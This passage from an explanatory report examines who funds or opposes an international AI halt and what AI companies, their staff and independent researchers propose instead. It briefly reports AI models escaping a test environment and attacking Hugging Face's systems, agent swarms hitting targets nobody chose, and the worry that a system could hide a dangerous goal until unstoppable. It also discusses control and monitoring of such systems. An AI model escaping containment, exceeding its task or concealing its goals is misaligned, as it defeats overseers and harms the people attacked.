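MIRI thanks Moskovitz by name and doesn't mention Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving, so the gift is evidence of what he will fund but doesn't show that Coefficient's staff recommended it. It also doesn't prove that he endorses the November 2025 agreement. MIRI still does a small amount of technical alignment research, and a donor might value its warnings about superintelligence without accepting its remedy. But anyone who gave MIRI $10 million in 2026 knew that most of the money would go to a campaign for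 a halt.

### The campaign groups have much less

PauseAI told potential donors in June 2026 that its money would run out in October. It said it needed $300,000 a year to keep its executive team and hold two conferences. With about $1 million, it would hire a policy director, a fundraiser and more organizers, and with $3.5 million it would run its first paid campaigns. Moskovitz's gift to MIRI was about 33 times the $300,000 budget.

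Losing the central staff would not necessarily end PauseAI's work. David Gould, a founding director of PauseAI Australia, wrote that his group did not rely on the money and that its volunteers would carry on if the global organization stopped for a time. But PauseAI argued to donors that scattered volunteers need a central organization to turn them into a political force, and volunteers can't easily fill that role themselves.

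PauseAI US seems to be in a better position. Elmore has named FLI and SFF among its many funders and rejected a suggestion that it was struggling to raise money. She argued that having varied donors left it freer to pursue its mission than charities that depend on Open Philanthropy. But its funders are less varied than that suggests, since FLI also funds PauseAI and SFF also funds MIRI. If either changed its priorities, several halt campaigns would lose money at the same time.

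FLI is unusual in that it both campaigns and makes grants. Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that Moskovitz and Tuna donated $1 million to FLI about a decade ago to help reduce the risks of AI. That was long before FLI's 2023 pause letter, so the donation isn't evidence of their view on pausing.

### What has Coefficient Giving said about pause advocacy?

Coefficient Giving has no known policy for or against funding halt advocacy. The closest thing to an explanation came from an Open Philanthropy employee, who stressed that he was giving only personal opinions. He was unsure what to think of Elmore and PauseAI. He thought raising public awareness of catastrophic risk seemed very good, but that calling for a pause was "complicated". Some policies that people call a pause might be bad, he thought. The public seemed to support the idea, but it might put off the experts policymakers defer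 to, or it might start a useful discussion of narrower rules. He also worried that activists sometimes overstated or simplified their claims.

The employee based his view of ControlAI on its campaign against responsible scaling policies, in which AI companies promise to pause under certain conditions. ControlAI had called these policies counterproductive "safety-washing". He agreed that they were insufficient, but feared that calling them harmful would discourage companies from adopting any. He was more positive about FLI. He thought its pause letter had started a public conversation in the European Union that made other groups' quieter meetings with policymakers more productive.

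He also said that his approval of a project would not have been enough for a grant, because Open Philanthropy had a higher standard and was sometimes the wrong funder. It had funded AI policy advocacy by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, and by the policy writer Sam Hammond because he thought both knew how to reach the relevant audiences. He said increasingly hostile critics limited how open Open Philanthropy could be about its reasoning.

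In 2024, Good Ventures decided to stop funding a handful of smaller causes, which made up less than 5 percent of its annual giving. Some critics connect the lack of grants for halt advocacy to this decision, but the connection is weak because the causes known to have lost support include wild animal welfare, invertebrate welfare and research on whether digital minds deserve moral consideration, but not campaigns for a pause. The decision might have hurt such campaigns indirectly, because Open Philanthropy said it would be more selective about grants that demanded much of Good Ventures' limited attention. In October 2025, Good Ventures became open again to funding work on digital minds and a wider range of right-of-center AI policy work, case by case. When Open Philanthropy changed its name the following month, it said Good Ventures planned to keep increasing its giving.

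### Karnofsky wanted a pause but did not campaign for one

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, wrote an essay on pausing AI in 2023. He said the views were his and not Open Philanthropy's, and disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He has since joined Anthropic. In the essay, he put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI between 10 and 90 percent if developers built sufficiently advanced systems soon, using roughly their approach at the time.

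Karnofsky wrote that if everyone shared his views, governments would enforce a worldwide pause on work to make general AI more capable than the best existing systems, on algorithms that would contribute to this, and on building more of the hardware most useful for large training runs. Work could resume once it was clear how to go a little further with negligible risk of catastrophe, and would then stop again. The whole process might take decades.

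Karnofsky's version is close in scope to MIRI's halt. It is arguably stricter on chips, since he would stop production of the most useful ones, whereas MIRI's agreement focuses on tracking them. It is looser on training, because he would freeze the frontier where it stood, while MIRI's cap is below the frontier. His small supervised steps also resemble a controlled takeoff.

Karnofsky's doubts concerned what a campaign would actually produce. A pause in a few countries might send researchers elsewhere. Rules that relied on developers' honesty might drive out the cautious ones and leave the field to the reckless. A temporary ban on large training runs could also store up progress, because companies would keep buying chips and researchers would keep improving their methods. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the rate MIRI's agreement assumes, developers emerging from a three-year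 ban could get

3 × 3 × 3 = 27

times as much from each operation as before, even without any new chips. Capabilities might then jump far faster than they would have without the ban.

Despite that argument, Karnofsky thought some incomplete pauses would probably be good. One was a US law that stopped training above the scale of the day's best models, had broad public support and aimed to last until scientists could bound the risks. He held this view even if the law did not restrict hardware or algorithms and had no international enforcement, because it would signal to the world how serious the danger was. He thought a pause by executive order would be bad if the next president was likely to cancel it and enforcement was patchy. Chips and algorithms would keep improving in both cases, so the main difference is whether the pause would last. He had little confidence in either judgment.

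He chose to work on responsible scaling policies because people who disagreed about the size of the risk could still agree to stop under stated conditions. He doubted that anyone could build a large coalition for an immediate pause. One reader replied that surveys already showed considerable public support for a global pause. Another doubted that this support would last if governments stopped chip production, causing job losses and stock market falls. Polls can't settle that disagreement if their questions don't mention these economic effects.

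Karnofsky also wrote that at least someone should campaign for a pause, partly to learn whether the public could be mobilized. He did not want people to mistake his own lack of advocacy for opposition. A funder who agreed with him on both points could reasonably have paid PauseAI to test this, so his essay alone does not explain the absence of grants.

### Was it disagreement about the policy?

Tuna's remarks to Forbes India suggest that she wants something more moderate than a halt. She compared AI with nuclear energy, saying that early accidents led the United States to regulate nuclear energy almost out of existence. In her view, earlier and more thoughtful rules could have prevented the accidents and left more room for innovation. She also said that managing AI's risks requires coordination between companies and between countries. She might therefore support international limits on AI,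 but a halt lasting decades looks much like the outcome she regrets in nuclear power.

The employee's comments and Open Philanthropy's early doubts about MIRI's research are also consistent with disagreement on the merits. So is its record of supporting efforts to test AI models for dangerous capabilities, since a conditional pause depends on such tests. Critics attribute that record to too much trust in AI companies. Disagreement on the merits is still the explanation that needs the fewest assumptions, but it rests on statements by individuals, and Coefficient has not adopted it as a position.

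### Habryka's accusation: fear for the funder's reputation

Oliver Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind the online forum LessWrong. After the 2024 cuts, he wrote that Open Philanthropy avoided grantees who might say weird or controversial things, embarrass Moskovitz or strain his relationships. He listed MIRI among the organizations that could no longer get Open Philanthropy's money. He also said that telling Anthropic to stop was riskier for a grantee than mixing criticism with praise. Habryka is an interested party, because Open Philanthropy had stopped funding everything Lightcone did except LessWrong. He called his account speculation but said he was confident about the broad trend.

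He said that Open Philanthropy would not fund AI policy work even slightly to the right of center because Moskovitz was active in the Democratic Party. Good Ventures announced in 2025 that it would consider more such work, which implied that it had previously considered less. This supports his claim that politics affected grants, but not his claim about why MIRI received none.

In a reply to Habryka, Moskovitz accepted that his decisions had produced a chilling effect, but said this "wasn't what I was aiming for" and that he would try to reduce it. He explained that grants took attention and caused him worry, in addition to the money he spent. For example, he feared retribution for his national political work, but accepted that burden because he believed in the work. He was less willing to accept such burdens for causes that had not convinced him, such as insect welfare.

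If that is right, a refusal on reputational grounds would also suggest limited belief in a halt, since a donor who strongly believed in one would presumably have accepted some embarrassment to support it. Moskovitz's gift to MIRI counts against the idea that he considers the institute too embarrassing to support. But it can't disprove Habryka's account of 2024, because Moskovitz may have changed his mind since then, and a personal gift does not show that Coefficient has relaxed its standards.

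### Elmore's accusation: a preference for Anthropic

Elmore alleged that Open Philanthropy gave her "the runaround" because it wanted Anthropic to win. She too is an interested party, since she applied for a grant and did not get one, and she offered no evidence of this motive in that exchange.

Moskovitz did invest in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021, and he served as a nonvoting observer on its board. He and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in early 2025. Tuna told Forbes India that the move was meant to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest" and to return any large gain to philanthropy. Her explanation is the closest the funders have come to answering Elmore, though it was not a reply to her. The stake was worth an estimated $500 million in November 2025 and billions a year later, when Anthropic went public.

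After moving the shares, the couple no longer stand to profit from them personally, but they still have a conflict of interest in their giving. A halt on frontier training would probably reduce Anthropic's value, leaving less money for their other causes. That gives them a reason to be wary of a halt, but it doesn't show that they have acted on it.

Moskovitz's statements and actions in 2026 fit Elmore's theory badly. In November he told the New York Times that "Anthropic and everyone else on the frontier should slow down and stop racing", as Jacobine quotes him. By then he had also given $10 million to an institute that wants governments to forbid Anthropic's central business. A donor determined to see Anthropic win would be unlikely to do either. He called for a slower pace rather than a halt, and neither the statement nor the gift shows what Open Philanthropy's staff thought when Elmore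 applied. But the only public support for her theory is the financial interest itself.

### What would opposition look like?

Grantmakers reject or never consider most of the projects they could support. One participant in the discussion with Elmore noted that a refusal can mean anything from strong opposition to a near miss. A funder may also think that a good project has enough money from other sources, that its leaders are inexperienced, or that the funder's name would do the project more harm than good.

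Opposition would be easier to establish if Coefficient had a written rule against funding pause campaigns, barred recipients of other grants from calling for a pause, or paid for work arguing against a halt. If it regularly funded small advocacy groups with short track records that favored moderate regulation, but regularly refused equally competent groups that favored a halt, their support for a halt would also be the likely reason for the refusals.

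One critic has alleged that Open Philanthropy did more than decline to fund advocacy. He said he had seen it try to block several efforts to explain AI risk to policymakers. He expected it to answer that the people involved were too inexperienced and might do harm, and he thought the practice had since become less severe. He named no cases, and his complaint was about blunt talk of AI risk in general, which might come as readily from supporters of ordinary regulation as from supporters of a halt.

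Habryka said Open Philanthropy had repeatedly discouraged him from working on SFF, which he saw as a way to make the field less dependent on a single funder. Moskovitz apologized for any such discouragement and said he also wanted more independent donors. SFF later gave MIRI its $1.6 million match, so discouraging work on SFF could have reduced the money for halt advocacy even if no one at Open Philanthropy intended that.

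## What do AI companies and their safety staff say about a halt?

Anthropic and OpenAI want to keep building more capable AI. Neither supports an international halt, although since mid-2026 both have called for ways to slow development. The best evidence of Google DeepMind's position is a few remarks by its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, who has sounded more willing to pause than the heads of the other two companies. Some safety researchers describe the danger in terms close to MIRI's. But when more than a thousand company employees signed a letter about it in July 2026, they asked for preparations to slow down rather than a halt.

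### The conditional pause

The companies' first alternative to a halt was a conditional pause, which begins only when a specified danger sign appears. A researcher argued for this under a pen name in a 2023 online debate and said only that they worked at a major AI lab. The argument is therefore one employee's view, not company policy.

The researcher wanted governments to require conditional pauses by law. One possible danger sign was an AI system's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. A developer might have to stop once its system could do 80 percent of the subtasks this requires with 80 percent reliability. It could continue only after producing enough evidence that the harm would not occur.

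Stopping later would give safety researchers more powerful models to study. The evidence of danger would also be clearer by then, so governments might maintain the pause for longer. The researcher also expected a conditional pause to win much wider support than a ban on every system more powerful than GPT-4, because most people can agree not to build something very dangerous and nobody would have to give up what they were already doing. The researcher conceded that a flat ban is easier to explain, harder to game and less likely to start too late, but said regulators could guard against a late start by setting a cautious threshold.

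The researcher tentatively ranked something like MIRI's halt as the best outcome, but set it aside as unrealistic. The halt would be a worldwide stop to progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that can do any intellectual work about as well as people), perhaps with one closely monitored government project. One reader replied that treaties take years to negotiate, so governments that wait for a danger sign before they start talking will be too late. They could avoid this by negotiating a conditional treaty in advance, which is close to what MIRI calls an off-switch.

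Anthropic adopted a conditional pause in its Responsible Scaling Policy, pledging to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Some halt advocates accused it of using the pledge to make a moratorium look extreme. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the pledge from version 3.0 of the policy. This casts doubt on the idea that a conditional pause requires nobody to give anything up. A promise to stop is easy for a company to make while the danger sign is far away, but once the sign is near, stopping means losing ground to competitors who made no promise. The 2023 researcher wanted a law that bound every developer, so Anthropic's retreat is evidence against voluntary pledges more than against conditional pauses in general.

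OpenAI similarly pledged to pause development if a system reached the "critical" level of risk in its safety policy, until it could build better controls, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Several outside experts thought the incident might have crossed the critical threshold, but OpenAI had not confirmed this when Nolan wrote. A company that sets the condition for a pause and also judges whether it has been met can delay that decision when a pause would harm it most.

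OpenAI says it later suspended the training and testing of its strongest models, in September, to work on safety and security, at a "real competitive cost" (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026). So a leading company can stop some work on its own, at least briefly.

### Karnofsky's argument that many developers want to race

Karnofsky, the Open Philanthropy co-founder, had once hoped for a worldwide pause. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2025, he explained why he now worked at Anthropic. He argued that too many participants in the AI race don't believe in the risks, and that some may not care about them. He therefore said it explained almost nothing about AI to call the race a coordination problem, as people often do, in which every company would rather go slowly but none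 can risk slowing down alone.

He therefore expected Anthropic's competitors to be delighted if it slowed down, because they would have a better chance of winning and could hire the people who wanted to be at the frontier. If everyone who shared his worries left the AI industry, he predicted only "a slight slowing down", mostly from having fewer talented people working on capabilities. He wanted AI to progress more slowly but thought this way of slowing it would be bad overall. In his view, a safety-minded company at the frontier can develop cheap safety measures for others to copy, try out policies that regulators might later require, and gather evidence about what advanced AI can do.

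Karnofsky's argument is a reasonable defense of working at Anthropic, but it is a weak objection to MIRI's agreement, which would bind all developers, including those who want to race. MIRI expects some people to resist, so its plan includes inspections and sanctions. Karnofsky himself said that a high assurance of safety would require everyone to follow the same rules, and that he saw no way to get to low risk without government policy. His argument does suggest that a halt would be hard to win politically, since companies that want to race will presumably lobby against it.

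Karnofsky and MIRI also differ over how much a careful company can achieve. He rated humanity's handling of AI close to zero out of ten, but still gave roughly even odds that things would go well if people stayed this reckless. He thought early human-level systems might do millions of person-years of useful work, including safety research, before superintelligence arrived. Better safety measures at a few companies could matter a great deal if he is right, but would make little difference if MIRI is right that superintelligence built with present methods would almost certainly kill everyone.

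Karnofsky has a financial interest in Anthropic through his wife. That is a reason to check his argument carefully, but it isn't evidence of whether other developers would slow down.

### What Hassabis and Amodei said about an agreed pause

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries joined in, Hunt reported. Because his condition was that others take part, rather than that a model fail a safety test, he was closer in that respect to MIRI than to the conditional pause in a company's safety policy. But he did not commit Google DeepMind to stopping alone, and in Hunt's account he did not say how long the pause would last or on what terms it would end.

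Amodei was more doubtful that such a pause could happen. He has said he wishes the world had five to ten years before AGI arrives, but that geopolitical adversaries are building the technology at a similar pace and an agreement for both sides to slow down would be very hard to enforce. MIRI's draft agreement is largely an attempt to solve this enforcement problem by locating chips and inspecting data centers. Amodei's doubt would be justified if a government could hide enough chips for a dangerous training run or refused to admit inspectors.

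He has also distanced himself from people who think building superintelligence would probably lead to catastrophe. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he said they make a hidden assumption that AI systems will be "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal". Yudkowsky complained that this misrepresented the argument. Readers disagreed with each other in the discussion *On the Adolescence of Technology*. One said the supposed assumption was a conclusion that people had argued for carefully, while another had little sympathy for Yudkowsky's complaint.

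The disagreement affects policy because Amodei thinks developers can learn to make AI safe by studying and correcting real systems. MIRI thinks a system may behave well while it is weak and reveal a dangerous goal only when nobody can stop it. If so, evidence from today's models would be a poor guide to how the first system that could take over would behave.

### The companies ask for an option to slow down

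In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that slowing AI development "would likely be a good thing" if this were possible, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. A week later, Sam Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an international organization that could coordinate action, including "slowing frontier development when needed". Both companies were worried about AI systems taking over the work of building their successors. OpenAI still planned to build an automated AI researcher and expected AI to do a significant share of its research by March 2028.

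An international body with the power to slow development could help enforce MIRI's halt. OpenAI would use such a body to let safety work keep pace with progress, while MIRI wants development halted without waiting for safety work to fall further behind. Neither company proposed a date or a limit.

That month, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. Soares of MIRI complained, apparently about this essay, that Amodei was "back to softpedaling" after Anthropic's franker post. *Alex Amadori's Shortform* quotes Soares's complaint that the essay devoted five large subsections to topics such as AI's positive impact and securing leadership by democracies, but only one passing line to losing control of AI.

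Amadori, whose colleagues had published a post called "Anthropic did not call for a pause", also objected to relying on one coalition's lead. He argued that everyone would still have to cut corners to win, and that the losing side might attack before the coalition gained a decisive advantage. His objection applies to a slowdown among democracies but much less to MIRI's proposed agreement, which would make China a founding member.

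### The July staff letter

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter published on July 28, asks the US government to support international work on technical and governance tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories warn that AI capabilities could accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that companies and countries face strong pressure not to slow down alone. They ask the government to prepare for a slowdown but don't say that one should begin.

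In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz counted 1,224 signatories the day after the letter appeared. The letter's site later listed 1,386. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it as companies. Mowshowitz reports no endorsement from Google DeepMind, although its chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, and its head of AI safety and alignment, Anca Dragan, signed. Other executives who signed include Amodei and Pachocki. In its endorsement, OpenAI described a need to pace progress "at some point in the future".

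The signatories gave different reasons for supporting the request. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown "or an indefinite ban on AI development", which is as close to MIRI's demand as any statement Mowshowitz collected. His colleague Leo Gao wrote that humanity had to coordinate a slowdown to survive. Another OpenAI signatory opposed stopping and promised to fight a permanent pause. Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, supported having the option but did not say anyone should use it yet.

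Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many signatories he had spoken to "don't want a pause". That is probably true of many of them, but not of Gao, who wanted a slowdown, or Carroll, who was open to a ban. The letter's wording allowed people with all of these views to sign, so the signatures don't show how many hold each one.

Soares thought that wording was the main weakness. In a reply to the letter that Mowshowitz reproduces, he called it "decent by the standards of 2024" but said it still understated the danger. He objected to its opening claim that AI could dramatically improve the future but that the outcome was "not guaranteed". He argued that if experts disagreed over whether a bridge had a small or an overwhelming chance of collapsing, officials would close it at once, and its engineers would not begin a statement by praising the better commute it might bring.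 He also doubted that security measures or stronger oversight could contain AI systems that were rapidly improving themselves.

Soares suggested saying that society may need "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control", and did not ask the signatories to demand an immediate halt. His wording is closer to the letter than MIRI's agreement is. He and the signatories both ask for an option, but he would name stopping as its purpose and state the danger more plainly.

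Mowshowitz agreed that this version was better but thought the word "stop" would have lost many signatures. Soares called "pace" a weasel word, but Mowshowitz defended it because it distinguished the request from earlier campaigns for a pause or a shutdown. Soares still thanked the organizers. MIRI also shared research that might help build the tools the letter requested, including a finding that outsiders can exactly reproduce a model's internal calculations if its operator reports enough information. An inspector could use this to check whether a computer had run the model its operator declared.

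### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026. In a post that received 153 million views in 36 hours, he accused AI companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", as quoted in Common Dreams. He said the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In a CNN interview, he warned that the danger could grow dramatically as soon as 2027 or 2028, once AI systems could do AI research themselves.

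Two safety researchers still at Anthropic supported his account of what their colleagues believe. Evan Hubinger wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. He added that "we do not yet have a plan" for aligning superintelligence, and he saw no clear sign that one was coming. Samuel Marks said that AI developers believed their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, and that more senior employees were generally more concerned.

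Hubinger's estimate exceeds the 10 percent that MIRI's agreement treats as enough to justify a halt. But in the remarks that Common Dreams quotes, Hubinger, Marks and Coxon don't ask governments to impose one. They may think a halt would fail, they may prefer another remedy, or they may only have been describing the danger. Their remarks support MIRI's claim that people inside the companies are frightened, but don't show whether those people want the halt MIRI proposes.

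Coxon also said that developers who were worried about AI feared slowing down because a rival company or country might overtake them. Karnofsky had played down this coordination problem a year earlier, while the July letter described the same pressure. Coxon and Karnofsky can both be partly right, since some developers might slow down if they could trust others to do so, while others would see a rival's slowdown as an opportunity.

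### Amodei's case for pacing

A few days after Coxon's post, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies had to improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, and in the Hugging Face incident a swarm of AI agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that in six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm might take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

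Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would embed outside evaluators among its staff and give them almost the same access as employees, so that they could check its safety practices. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, with government help where the law made this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also wanted companies to set voluntary standards while laws were being written.

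Amodei said that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He still thought the pause that FLI had called for in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He compared studying them to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. In 2026, however, he thought researchers could greatly reduce the risks with an additional year or two.

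His comparison is a good reason to study stronger models, but it doesn't show that a pause in 2023 would have been useless. A pause would also have given governments time to negotiate and build inspection systems, neither of which requires a frontier model. MIRI's halt would give them time for the same work, and it is partly meant to set up controls before dangerous systems exist.

Amodei's plan also protects America's position much more than MIRI's does. He wrote that pacing could gain time without sacrificing the United States' lead in AI, whereas MIRI accepts that a halt would give up that lead. The Indian Express reports that he backed tighter restrictions on China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, along with measures against the theft of models. MIRI's agreement would instead offer access to AI infrastructure as an incentive to join.

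The heads of the other leading companies responded quickly. Altman agreed that they needed to "pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators. He had already told staff that OpenAI was open to slowing down alongside other leading labs, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026). Elon Musk of xAI wrote that "Dario is right", and Hassabis said the essay pointed to "the right path forward". Common Dreams reported that other AI chief executives were less supportive.

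These replies count against the strongest version of Karnofsky's claim, since several executives at leading AI companies now said they would accept a slower race. But agreeing in a social media post commits an executive to little, and the less supportive executives fit his description better. Miotti had made clear that ControlAI did not think pacing would remove the danger, even if everyone took part.

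### New limits in November

AI companies have discussed several ways to pace development, and Altman described three of them to OpenAI's employees, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*. OpenAI's proposals became more specific on November 22, 2026, when Pachocki proposed common limits that developers would promise not to cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. Altman endorsed the idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be or when it should take effect.

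He suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probability *pᵢ* to each of the *N* tokens that actually come next in a test passage, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *pᵢ*).

A model's perplexity is 8 if it always gives the correct token a probability of one in eight, and 4 if the probability is always one in four. Better prediction lowers perplexity, so Pachocki's limit would set a minimum perplexity. To get comparable results, the companies would have to test their models on the same text and agree on how to divide it into tokens.

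Unlike MIRI's limit on computing power, a perplexity limit would not weaken as algorithms improved, because it measures how well the trained model predicts text. But developers can use later training to make a model better at tasks such as programming without improving its general text prediction much, and a perplexity limit might miss this. OpenAI wants to use other evaluations as well.

On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, set out the broader position in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" but wanted limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to NDTV Profit, they reasoned that even a perfectly aligned system might slip beyond human control. Developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold, and society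 could raise the limits as confidence in safety grew. OpenAI also said it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier company should be willing to say the same.

This is a conditional pause extended to the whole industry. In one way it concedes more than pacing does, since OpenAI accepts that some systems may be too capable to build even if they are aligned. But OpenAI's limits would restrict how far superintelligence could go, whereas MIRI would prevent anyone from building it until the world had good reason to think it safe.

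The same day, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Better verification might answer his worry about authoritarian states, but it would probably not win him over, because his other two reasons would apply even if every country obeyed a treaty.

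Amodei objected to treating AI development as a gamble with a fixed chance of disaster. He argued that the risk depends on how developers and societies behave, and that the right choices can make it very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, described this as a belief that operational excellence and moderate caution are enough. He accepted that careless developers could make things much worse but thought that even Anthropic's standards were woefully inadequate. MIRI is more pessimistic still, because it doubts that anyone yet has a method that would work on superintelligence, however carefully applied.

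Amodei did propose laws that could stop particular projects. He wanted the government to be able to block a model's training, internal use or release if the model posed an unacceptable risk. Such a law would resemble the pledge Anthropic had dropped in February, but a company could not remove it by rewriting its own policy. He also proposed that companies wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones.

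Anthropic itself took two smaller steps. It agreed to try a 14-day waiting period, and it postponed pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage of building a model, for its next flagship by at least six weeks. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if security had not improved enough by January. Smaller research projects continued. The delay came less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut on November 19, which raised $81.3 billion and brought in many new shareholders.

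Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, estimated how much time these measures would gain in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He stressed that his estimates for the longer waiting period were very uncertain. For those, he made the generous assumption that the period starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model.

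| Measure | Median delay |
|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months until AI fully automates AI research; 3.5 to 5 months until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| Waiting period of 14 days, kept up as AI research accelerates | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks for the same two milestones |
| Pretraining delay of six weeks | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities arrive |

The pretraining delay has a small effect because research continues in the meantime, although Lifland thought his model slightly underestimated the effect. He welcomed the waiting periods as useful practice but wanted longer ones. He also argued for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible while trying to negotiate an international slowdown. The longest delay he estimated is under half a year, while Amodei hoped in September to gain a year or two, and MIRI's halt might last decades.

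## Why do some independent safety researchers prefer a slow, supervised build-up?

The AI companies' proposals might gain a year or two. Some researchers outside the companies share much of MIRI's worry and want governments to gain much more time, but without stopping AI development. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* described how the United States and China could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 while supervised AI systems kept improving. This is a controlled takeoff, and the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, calls its version Plan A. The project recommends this plan but does not predict that it will happen. Its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, expects AI to advance much faster by default. His median estimate is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview from the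 same month.

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, called Plan A the best plan anyone had written up, though he thought it unlikely to happen. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, called it the best summary of the possible plans for preventing an AI catastrophe, but he was praising the document more than choosing between the plans. Mowshowitz quotes both men in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, and neither presented his view as Redwood's.

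The scenario also covers four alternatives: a shutdown (Plan S), sabotaging China's projects, using a lead over China to do safety work, and racing. Lifland, giving only his own view, ranks a shutdown second, behind Plan A, while MIRI ranks it first. His preferred version of a shutdown would halt AI progress for at least three to five years and then resume it much more slowly than Plan A would.

### How Plan A would work

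Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains its steps in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). In the late 2020s, a US president realizes that the government can't control AI while racing China, and proposes that the two countries regulate AI together. China agrees, partly because it is losing the race and would benefit from an enforced tie.

The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips and locate the existing ones. The largest data centers are too big to hide, and sales records lead to most of the remaining chips. The team estimates that these methods would find 98.5 percent of existing chips. Every chip then goes to a licensed data center that both countries' auditors can inspect. Alexander says the monitoring technology would take another year or two to develop.

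Like Plan A, MIRI's agreement starts by gathering chips where inspectors can monitor them. MIRI would then hold training below its cap, while under Plan A, companies such as OpenAI and Alibaba would keep training stronger models, up to a ceiling that both governments raise together.

| Period in the scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2029 to 2030 | The US and China make a deal, gather the chips and pause briefly |
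| Early 2030s | Training resumes under a rising ceiling; most progress comes from adding chips, not from better algorithms |
| Mid-2030s | Progress stops at about the level of top human experts, and these systems work on alignment under supervision |
| About 2040 | Once people are very confident in the systems' alignment, AI takes over some powers of government and superintelligence follows |

Companies would have to publish their research, so that nobody could gain much from a secret discovery. A consortium of governments would decide which published algorithms were too dangerous to use.

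In the 2030s, safety would depend mainly on control, which means keeping the AI systems in guarded data centers and monitoring what they do in case they are not aligned. Alexander accepts that this would fail against a superintelligence, so the scenario delays building one until alignment research has succeeded. He treats 2040 as a date chosen partly for the story, and would wait until 2100 if trusted AI systems advised it. By the time the systems gave that advice, though, people would already have given them control over things like nuclear weapons, and a mistake about their alignment would be hard to undo.

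### Does alignment need decades?

Scher and colleagues want states to prepare for a halt lasting decades because experts disagree about how hard alignment is and nobody can be confident of a solution. They concede that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially compared with today's race. A critic commenting online on their report agreed that the world might need decades, but complained that the paper sometimes reads as if it certainly will. The critic wrote that if researchers could solve alignment sooner, the speed of their work in the meantime would matter a great deal.

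Another supporter of Plan A in that debate was someone a participant called Thomas, probably Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project. He thought people should estimate how much each year gained before superintelligence raises the chance of success. He expected that chance to be substantially higher with years or decades than with no time. He thought only someone with a very strong version of the belief that current alignment plans are doomed would reject Plan A.

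Replying to Plan A, Soares of MIRI called it the best concrete vision of a positive future he had seen, but doubted that it would work as written. He expects honest alignment research to show that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like modern methods, and expects people to continue anyway. He didn't consider an attempt at Plan A "completely fatal", because an especially competent and lucky humanity might notice the warning signs and switch to a shutdown.

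Neither side can measure how hard alignment is. That uncertainty is a good reason to design an agreement that *can* last for decades, but it doesn't show that a halt should last that long. For the same reason, supporters of Plan A have little basis for expecting five years of work by expert-level AI to be enough.

### Can more capable AI systems safely help?

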